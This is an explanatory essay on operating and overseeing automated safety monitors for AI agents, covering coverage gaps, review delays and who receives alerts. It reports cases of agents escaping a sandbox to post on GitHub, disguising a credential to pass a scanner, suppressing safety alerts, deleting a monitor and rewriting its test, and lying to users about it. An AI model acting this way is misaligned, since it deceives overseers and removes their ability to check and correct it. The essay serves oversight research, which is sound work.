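# Who should run AI-based safety monitors, and who should receive their findings

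## What automated safety monitors do and who might run them

An automated safety monitor is an AI model, together with its supporting software, that reads records of another AI system's actions and flags whatever looks dangerous or unauthorised. Monitors are mostly used on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software. A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but an agent can also delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger while nobody is watching.

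Companies that build AI use monitors because their agents produce far more activity than people could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a count from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of about 30,000 agents working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. So one AI model reads another's work first, and people review a small part of what it flags. Who should run these monitors and who should receive their findings are open questions. The candidates are the companies that build AI, the companies that use it, outside evaluators, licensed auditors and governments.

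### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software company asks an agent to repair a failing test, a small program that checks whether a larger one still works. The agent runs the test and finds that the test fails because it doesn't have permission to open the folder containing its data file. Before each step, the agent's model writes out its reasoning as text, called its chain of thought. Here it reasons roughly that the test can fetch files from the web, so a public copy would solve the problem. The agent then issues a command to upload the whole folder to a public file-sharing site, but the company's firewall blocks the connection. The agent repairs the test another way and reports success without mentioning the attempted upload.

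The engineer sees a passing test. The rest of what happened is in the transcript, which records the session's instructions, chain of thought, and every tool call and result.

A few minutes later, the company's software sends the transcript to the monitor, along with a description of what agents may do, which behaviours to look for and how to grade them. The monitor returns a short summary, points to the upload command and assigns a severity, say "high" on a scale from low to critical, because nobody had authorised the agent to send files outside the company and the folder held a password. The transcript is now an alert. A low-severity alert might only add one to a weekly count, but a high-severity alert goes to a reviewer. Because monitors can raise false alarms, the reviewer checks the summary against the transcript and asks the engineer whether anyone approved the upload. Nobody did, so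 the reviewer escalates the alert, which means passing it to people with the authority to investigate or act. Here that is the security team, which can replace the password, narrow the agent's permissions and search other sessions for the same behaviour.

In real systems, most alerts never reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff read about 50, according to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues. Further automated steps filter and summarise the transcripts in between. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that those later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor had flagged. The alert in the invented example could have been discarded this way, or never raised if the engineer had used a tool that the company had not connected to the monitor. Coverage,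 the share of an AI system's activity that the monitor reads, is seldom uniform. Strong monitors are expensive to run, so developers often apply a cheap one broadly and keep the stronger one for riskier work, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The monitor in this story works offline, so it reviews actions after the agent has carried them out. Without the firewall, the files would have been public before any review. Real-time monitoring checks an action before it takes effect and can block it, but the agent has to wait while the check runs. Pistillo and colleagues observe that monitors of this kind generally stop a single action and leave the agent free to look for another route.

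Offline review has its own delays, which the same paper splits into the time from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to remedy. In a case OpenAI disclosed, its internal monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so almost all of the delay came after review had begun.

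### What there is to watch

Monitors can read quite different material, and the choice of material goes a long way towards settling who can do the watching.

When monitors check customers' use of a model, the usual worry is that a person will misuse it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers layer these checks. Fast classifiers, models that sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen requests and answers as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Offline monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the quick checks miss. All of this involves reading what customers write, so privacy restricts it in ways that it doesn't restrict other monitoring. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reports that some providers already scan chats to find and close the accounts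 of state-backed hackers. It also warns that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, and mentions the option of confining such monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Here the concern is misconduct by the AI system itself. According to GovAI, companies worry that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could exploit its access, for instance to sabotage AI safety research. Charnock and colleagues write that this access can include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety tests, live code and the ability to start training runs. They add that internal agents may work under fewer restrictions than public products. Monitoring internal use raises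 fewer concerns about customers' privacy and more about trade secrets. Outsiders normally see none of this use unless the developer gives them access.

Alerts about a training run are more urgent than alerts about an office agent, which may still be useful a week late. During much of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the process reinforces whatever earned a reward. If an unauthorised shortcut earned one and nobody noticed, the finished model is more likely to take that shortcut again. An alert therefore has to reach someone while the run can still be corrected, before the behaviour passes into the model's weights or into data for later stages.

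Industry-wide incident monitoring makes little use of transcripts. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, rely largely on press reports, though the database also takes public submissions. They capture harms only once they become public, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of the gap to companies' concern for their reputations, which keeps subtler failures hidden. Established high-risk industries also record near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

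### Operating, receiving and checking

A call for "independent monitoring" can mean several things, because three separate jobs hide inside the phrase.

Operating the monitor means choosing the model, writing its instructions, connecting it to the places where agents work, setting its coverage and deciding how suspicious a transcript must be to trigger an alert. The operator needs a constant supply of transcripts. For real-time monitoring, it also needs the power to halt an agent mid-task, which is a lot of power to give anyone outside the company.

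The form in which a monitor's findings arrive depends on who receives them. A reviewer gets the whole transcript, while a board of directors might get a monthly count of findings by severity. A public authority might get an incident report, which is a formal notice that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Counts and reports leave out information, and the sender decides what to omit unless a rule specifies what they must contain.

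Checking a monitor means finding out whether it, and the people who handle its alerts, catch what they should. Charnock and colleagues divide this into coverage, accuracy (how much harmful behaviour the monitor flags, and how much harmless behaviour it flags by mistake) and escalation (whether an alert reaches a suitable reviewer soon enough to prevent harm). Testers often use planted tests, which are transcripts they write to contain harmful behaviour, to see whether anyone notices. A checker who sees only the alerts can't tell whether a week without any means that the agents behaved well or that the monitor broke, so the checker also needs either access to the activity that the monitor didn't flag or the right to plant tests.

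In the file-upload case, one company runs the monitor, and its own staff receive the alert and plant any tests. Other arrangements divide these jobs among different organisations. A regulator that gets incident reports is a receiver, and it cannot tell from those reports alone how many alerts were never reported. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems, records or staff, is mainly a checker. An independent verification organisation, a private body that a state licenses to certify developers against set safety outcomes, is also mainly a checker. Pistillo and colleagues point to existing and proposed American legislation that aims to establish such bodies. None of these outsiders needs to operate a monitor, and a proposal that "the government should monitor AI" does not specify which of the jobs the government would take on.

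### Who sees what

The parties differ in what they can see, how quickly they can act on it, and what they stand to gain or lose. The table shows each party's usual position, though a contract or statute can change any entry.

| Party | What it can see | How fast it can act | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Full transcripts of its own agents and training runs, chain of thought included; the model's side of customers' sessions, within privacy limits | Seconds to hours: it can block an action, end a run or withdraw a model | Wants to catch costly failures early; risks its reputation, trade secrets and lawsuits if findings get out |
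| Company using AI | Its agents' instructions and permissions, and what they did to its own systems; little about training or about other customers' trouble | Minutes to hours: it can stop an agent or cut its access, but only the developer can change the model | Often bears the damage first; would rather its own customers did not hear of it |
| Outside evaluator | From outside, the model's responses to the evaluator's tests; from inside, whatever systems, staff and records the agreement opens | Days to months: it can recommend and publish, but seldom stop anything | Builds its name on finding faults; depends on the developer for access and sometimes for income |
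| Government | Reports that the law requires, information that companies volunteer, and the results of its own tests | Usually days or weeks after the event; it can then give orders or impose penalties where the law allows | Answers to the public for harm; may also have an industry to promote, or an appetite for citizens' data |

The developer of an AI model and the company using it see different parts of the same event. Suppose the agent in the invented case ran on a model that the software company rents from a developer. The developer's servers handled the upload command, so the developer could flag it, but it may not know whether the company allows uploads to that site. The company knows its own rules and firewall, but sees only as much of the model's reasoning as the product displays. Stein and Dunlop distinguish the hosts that make a model available, the providers that build applications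 on it, the users, and the people whom the results affect, each with some information that the others lack. None of them can see every sign of harm, as Sidhu and colleagues also conclude. They cite work by Yan and colleagues (2025) on cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Charnock and colleagues write that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, which shows how a model responds but very little about the permissions and monitoring that surround it at work. Governments have sometimes had more access than the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. For live events,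 though, authorities mostly wait for a report, and an agent can do a great deal before it arrives. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The party with the best view

A monitor can observe more and respond faster if it runs inside the company that builds or operates the agent, but that company also has the strongest reason to keep the findings private. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) write in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, that the organisation that operates the agent "also controls the record, the labels, and the timing". In the invented case, the company stores the only transcript. It decides whether to file the upload under "attempted leak" or "misconfigured test", and when, if ever, to tell anyone.

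Companies have some self-protective reasons to stay silent. An outside evaluator might discover that a monitor missed unauthorised activity after the developer had assured the public that it worked. Courts can also order companies to disclose written findings, and Charnock and colleagues cite an American judge who made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They also see a problem with voluntary schemes, because a company that lets outsiders in takes on legal and reputational risks that a company can avoid by refusing them access.

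There are stronger reasons to withhold the details of how a monitor works. Publishing them can help rivals, and it can also help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the monitor. Full publication, meant to let outsiders check the monitor, would therefore make it less effective. The paper on internal deployments proposes giving summaries to the public and the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

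Companies also have incentives to disclose what their monitors find. Disclosure can win the trust of policymakers and customers, and a company that invites scrutiny may learn of a fault before it causes an accident. Proposals for outside oversight differ partly over how strong these incentives are. They seem more likely to lead a company to publish a general statement about its safety practices than to promptly release an embarrassing alert. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have so far disclosed how much work and review they hand over to AI agents voluntarily and sporadically, with each company using its own measures.

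Serious harm sometimes becomes public without the company disclosing it, because a victim complains or a newspaper finds out. The blocked upload has no victim, since no file left the company, and the test passes. If the company doesn't disclose the attempt, nobody outside will have a reason to ask about it.

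## Running the monitor inside the company that builds or uses the AI

AI developers run the monitors on their own agents, and most of what outsiders know about this monitoring comes from what the developers choose to publish. OpenAI published one of the more detailed accounts in March 2026, describing a monitor for the agents that write and repair code for its staff. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), these agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

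### From the end of a session to a human reviewer

When a session ends, the monitor receives the whole transcript, including the agent's chain of thought and the standing instructions OpenAI's engineers wrote for it. In March 2026 the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete can therefore trigger an alert even if no written rule forbids the deletion.

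Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor assigns a category and severity level to anything it finds and alerts the staff who investigate. OpenAI reserves the top level for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming, in which a model works towards a goal that it hides from the people in charge. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the alerts. They see only the sessions that the monitor has flagged. OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its employees' work other people read.

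The 30 minutes cover only the monitor's review. For the human response, Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's later technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI expects staff to pause an agent within 30 minutes unless they can quickly tell that the alert is false. Even if the company meets both targets, an agent that works for three days could do damage on the first day and go unchecked until the third, because the monitor's 30 minutes start only when the session ends.

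An alert may become what OpenAI calls an AI safety incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out a response plan for these incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Although the monitor grades alerts, staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, grade its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause.

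### What OpenAI found in five months

By March the monitor had been running for five months and had processed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level. IT Brief UK also reports that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed. OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how much the monitor missed.

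Most of the misbehaviour came from agents that were too eager to finish the task. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get round it, disguising what it was doing, before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this. Engineers rewrote them, and similar cases became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI has also described agents that tried to upload files to the public internet, much like the agent in the invented case. It found no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

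A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which gives a composite picture of monitoring across AI labs, also puts the number of cases that reach people in the tens per week. Serious misbehaviour may be about equally rare everywhere, or companies may tune their monitors and filters to produce roughly as many cases as a small team can read. Nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right.

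A small team is also a weak point in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them. A company could presumably speed up its reviews in a crisis, but nobody knows whether it could do so fast enough while the agents were still running.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed

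Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It also lists security monitoring and informal monitoring by staff as they use the models. Monitoring pull requests lets reviewers catch harmful changes before they enter the shared code.

Anthropic's human reviews are slower than OpenAI's targets. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August report, in which reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is fast enough to discover a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but far too slow to stop a particular agent. Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its AI-written summaries or the human review that follows them, and OpenAI similarly listed reliability standards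 for its human reviewers as future work.

Google and Meta have disclosed much less. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a roadmap for controlling AI agents in June 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that automated monitors now do most of the reviewing. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published alert counts, review times or the names of the teams that receive alerts.

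Both have told outsiders more in private. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies could redact or anonymise anything that concerned them, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not a highly robust one. The public can't tell from that finding which company's monitoring is weakest.

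### Why developers run their own monitors

A developer can monitor its own models without negotiating for access. An outside operator would need access to models that the public doesn't know about, and to their chain of thought. METR got both, but only through a pilot agreement, and any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Internal monitoring also exposes the transcripts, which may contain passwords or unpublished research, to fewer people.

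Intervening quickly is harder for an outside organisation. After the July attack, OpenAI announced that it would put significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring so that it could intervene sooner. The analyst firm Constellation Research describes the result as a multistage system that covers long sessions and training runs. It checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces and escalates whatever looks worrying. An outside organisation could run such a monitor only within the computer systems that run the model. It would also need either the authority to interrupt OpenAI's work or someone at OpenAI who would act on its decisions immediately.

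The developer can also fix the problems it finds. An outside monitor could have reported the agents that kept working around access restrictions, but only OpenAI could rewrite the instructions that encouraged this or retrain the model.

### When the operator also wants the product shipped

The managers who pay for a monitor also face delays to their models whenever its findings halt a run. Monitoring is also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that it adds 20% to the computing load during development.

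Pistillo and colleagues describe a slower kind of pressure. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit how fast a company can move, so removing each one speeds the company up more than removing the one before. They cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Human review is one of those steps, and a company could reduce it over many months without any manager deciding to ignore a warning.

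No developer appears to have published a case in which a manager read a serious alert and overruled it. That is weak evidence that managers don't do this, because the company would usually be the only party that knew. The failures on public record are mostly gaps and delays. For example, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki as a message board for about two months, and The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not detect this. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that after OpenAI learned of it, the company kept quiet for weeks while it dealt with the July attack.

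In September 2026, when an agent got past a network restriction to reach an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. The Next Web is therefore too sweeping when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Still, a company that relied on its monitor alone would not have known about the wiki.

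An operator can also switch off its own monitoring by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that Anthropic eventually found and disclosed itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. These classifiers are built to detect misuse by people, not misconduct by agents, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way.

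Sometimes it isn't clear whose job the review was. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected the network logs of those tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

### Who receives an alert and who can stop the agent

It makes sense to send alerts about a stolen password or an unexpected connection to the security team first. At large companies, security teams work around the clock and can cut off an agent's access in minutes. They are less suited to judging a transcript in which an agent deliberately did poor work on a safety experiment, because it involves no break-in. A safety team is more likely to recognise that behaviour and trace it to training. However, safety researchers often work beside the people who built the model, and may want to use it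 themselves. OpenAI involves both kinds of team, which seems sensible as long as one of them is clearly responsible for each alert.

Internal audit, the department that checks whether other departments follow the company's rules, usually reports to the board and not to the managers it examines. It is too slow to handle live alerts, but it could sample closed alerts every quarter and check whether the reasons for closing them were sound. This would expose a habit of dismissing inconvenient alerts.

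Boards meet too seldom to handle individual alerts, but they can settle disputes that managers can't be trusted to settle alone. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for outside evaluators' findings. The developer would make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company could use the same route for alerts from its own monitor.

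A company can let the monitor or any reviewer stop a single session, because little work is lost. Ending a large training run may waste weeks of computing, so a company will want someone more senior to decide, which adds delay. In the September case, the run continued for hours after a person had begun reviewing the alert. Whatever the cause of that delay, a reviewer with the power to suspend the run first and then ask for permission to end it could have shortened it.

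A company needs a way to settle disputes between the product team and the safety team over an alert. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* assigns the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, to recommend safeguards for powerful models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The rule covers safeguards for deployment, not single alerts, but it suggests that executives who also answer for revenue would decide a serious dispute over an alert. The committee is a much stronger check if it hears about every rejected recommendation rather than only those the executives raise.

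Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will always leave to people, such as shutting down agents or weakening oversight of them. The list could also name who decides when teams disagree. One workable rule would let a single reviewer suspend an agent, but require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the product team to restart it. A mistaken suspension would then waste some hours of work, and if a restart turned out to be a mistake, the company would have a record of who approved it and why.

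A person can hold this authority and still exercise little judgement. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had a covert assignment to favour one option, and their users chose it 86% of the time. Reviewers who start from an AI-written summary may be influenced in the same way, so they need time to read the transcript itself.

### The model that OpenAI took offline

OpenAI's handling of one unreleased model shows how a company uses these powers. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying.

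During one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which called for posting results to the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, then found one and published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

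In another session, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

A monitor that checks one action at a time can approve every step of such a sequence. OpenAI therefore withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole session. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

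Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI wanted to restore access to the model, and someone else might have graded these actions more harshly.

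OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often. The public learned of the pause only after it had ended. In its account, OpenAI does not name the person or committee that ordered the pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and describing the episode candidly. He objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to escape without removing its inclination to try, and that this will stop working as models improve. OpenAI also retrained the model, but it published no figure for how often the retrained model still tries to escape, and its replay results mainly concern how many attempts the safeguards caught. The decision to bring the model back therefore rested heavily on the monitor.

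The monitoring also depends on users, because they can resume a session that the monitor has paused. The user often knows best whether an action was acceptable, but also wants the job finished and may have waited hours for it. That conflict hardly matters when the monitor has misread a harmless command. But if it paused the session because the agent was trying to leave its sandbox, someone from the security team would be a better judge than the user.

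### What a business can see of a model it rents

A company that rents a model from a developer can also monitor its agents, but it can see less than the developer can. It can record the instructions and permissions it gives an agent, the files the agent changes, the connections the agent opens and the messages the agent sends to customers. It can have a model from a different supplier read those records, so the monitor doesn't depend on the developer whose agent it is checking.

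Some coding agents have a built-in monitor. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" and OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions so that the user needn't approve each one. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these checks stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the blocked categories and add exceptions. A customer who finds the interruptions annoying can therefore weaken the monitor. OpenAI cautions that its version "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

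The business also has to decide what happens after an alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with one important workflow and finding the point where an agent's proposal takes effect outside its workspace, such as when new code goes live or a customer receives a message. One named person or role should own the decision at that point, because otherwise an escalated alert never reaches anyone who can settle it. Reviewers should look for evidence that could prove the agent wrong, such as a test or a replay of its actions, and not count the agent's own explanation as proof. They should also record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, a sensible precaution given the 86% result.

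A review policy also needs to state both the percentage and the number of cases to review. If a firm runs 20,000 agent sessions a month and has people review 1% of them, that makes 200 reviews, or 50 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If nobody has those hours, the reviews will become a formality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends comparing reviewers' verdicts with the monitor's and recalibrating after any material change to the agents, their tools or the workload.

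A customer's monitor can catch less because the customer has only a limited view of the model's reasoning. Network records show a forbidden upload whatever the agent was thinking, but an agent that deliberately does a job badly may leave only mediocre work and a plausible explanation. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can record all of the reasoning text, though it still knows little about how the developer trained the model.

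The developer's monitors may also flag a customer's session without the customer finding out. A business that wants to know about such alerts should negotiate a contract that requires the developer to notify it by a set deadline and names the person at the business who will receive the notice.

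## Keeping logs and monitors independent of the AI being watched

A coding agent often runs with the permissions of the employee who started it. If that employee can delete a log or switch off a monitor, the agent may be able to do the same. If it does, a later review will find nothing wrong. Companies, auditors and governments can rely on a monitor only if the agent can't tamper with the monitor or the records the monitor reads.

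### Records that the agent can't change

METR argues in its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It says companies should therefore treat observability tools, the software that records what a computer system does, as "security-critical infrastructure". Engineers use these tools mostly to find faults, and may turn off some of the recording to save money. Under METR's proposal, companies would presumably let few people change the tools and have someone on duty to respond when they stop working.

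Some evidence already supports this worry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including active attempts to cover their tracks. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR judged that agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, but a single altered session may never prompt an investigation.

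The safest place to make a record is outside the machine where the agent works. Everything a model writes passes through the servers that run it, so those servers can copy it straight into storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Each entry can also carry a hash, a short string computed from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match, so anyone who kept a copy of yesterday's last hash can detect the change.

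The same technique can protect the records from tampering by the company. A developer could send its auditor or a regulator the last hash of each day without sharing any transcripts. If an investigation began months later, the recipient could check whether anyone had altered the records since.

Hashes can't reveal a session that nobody recorded. In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, produced a lower estimate that summer. They estimated that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. The two figures cover different traffic, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a company that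 counts only the sessions its monitor knows about will always get a figure close to 100%. It should take the total number of sessions from another source, such as the usage records of the servers that run the models, and look for sessions that used computing time but left no transcript.

A company's security team is probably the best owner for the agents' transcripts, because it doesn't depend on the agents finishing their work. It can also compare the transcripts with the firewall's log. If a connection appears in that log but in no transcript, the transcripts are incomplete or someone has changed them.

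Businesses that rent a model need their own records too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's monitoring alerts don't provide a complete audit history. The system also doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces, so a customer using that interface could mistake the absence of alerts for good behaviour.

### Who may change the monitor

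Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show how an agent can weaken a monitor during routine engineering work. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn staff feedback from Slack into evaluation tasks. To prevent a leak, the researcher told it not to send any messages. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the work stalled after 82 messages because the monitor could not save its reasons for flagging something. The researcher told the agent to change where the results were stored and rerun the job. The agent passed the work to a subagent, a second agent under its direction.

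At first both agents concluded that the rule against messages didn't apply to safety alerts. The first agent then reversed that conclusion and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

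Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, to copy a function from existing code. Another agent had warned the Astra agent never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent delegated the job, it loosened that requirement to "as appropriate", and both agents took this as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

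OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, but neither received a severity rating high enough to page the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they may have a tendency to avoid it. OpenAI plans to study this by rerunning the agents from the same points and examining the models' internal activity.

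Whichever explanation is right, an agent should not be able to change a monitor, its list of recipients or its tests without a named person's approval. That person should be from outside the team whose work the monitor checks. The tests need this protection as much as the monitor does. In the Astra case, the rewritten test would have passed because the monitor was gone.

OpenAI responded by giving Auto-Review, the model that checks its coding agents' risky actions, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security notes that Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, so this fix still depends on a model recognising such attempts. OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every type of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.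 That seems the stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change that removed the monitor. It would also deal with a problem OpenAI has seen several times, in which a monitored agent launches a new deployment with monitoring switched off.

Changes made by people need the same approval. Through human error, a setting left Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers off for contractors for almost a year. Even small changes matter, because a company can halve its alerts by rewriting the monitor's instructions or raising the threshold for suspicion. If each alert records which version of the monitor produced it, an auditor can tell whether a drop in alerts followed a change in the agents or in the monitor.

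A planted test will reveal a broken alert system only if it checks whether the alert reaches the person who should receive it. In the 3 October case, a test that checked only whether the monitor had recorded a finding would have passed.

### When the monitor and the agent are the same model

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could be reviewing the work of agents that ran on the same model. One reader of OpenAI's account objected that a model that had started to scheme might decide not to report itself. The reader added that people monitor an AI because they don't trust it.

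This problem can also arise when neither the agent nor the monitor is hiding anything. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so if that training taught the agent that a shortcut is acceptable, the monitor may treat it as acceptable too.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it. He argued that the strongest models should still do most of the monitoring for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from an obsession with completing the task. He added that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

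*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) supports the first part of that argument. OpenAI had many monitors read the work of a single model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they had more time to think. But the experiment measured only the monitors' skill, so it doesn't answer the objection that a skilled monitor might not report a copy of itself.

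In the October incidents, the subagent that silenced the alerts had first warned against doing so, but complied when the other agent ordered it to. The subagent wasn't a monitor, so this is only limited evidence, but it suggests that a second model offers little protection if it takes instructions from the first.

Using an older model as the monitor provides some independence. It lacks the faults specific to the newest model, but it comes from the same company and has probably learned from much of the same data. It may also misinterpret a stronger model's work. A small, cheap version of the newest model is less independent than it looks, because developers often train such versions on the larger model's output, which may pass on its faults.

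A model from another developer would be more independent, but a company probably won't want to send its unreleased research to a competitor. It could instead download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on its own servers. Simple rules can help too. A rule that flags every connection to an unapproved address can't judge intentions, but it doesn't share the agent's training.

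These monitors' results are most useful where they disagree. If an older model or a fixed rule flags a session that the newest model cleared, a person should read the transcript. A developer can choose its own monitors, but someone outside the team that built the watched model should track these disagreements. If the newest model proved lenient mainly towards copies of itself, that would be a strong reason to replace it as the main monitor.

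### Training that makes reasoning harder to read

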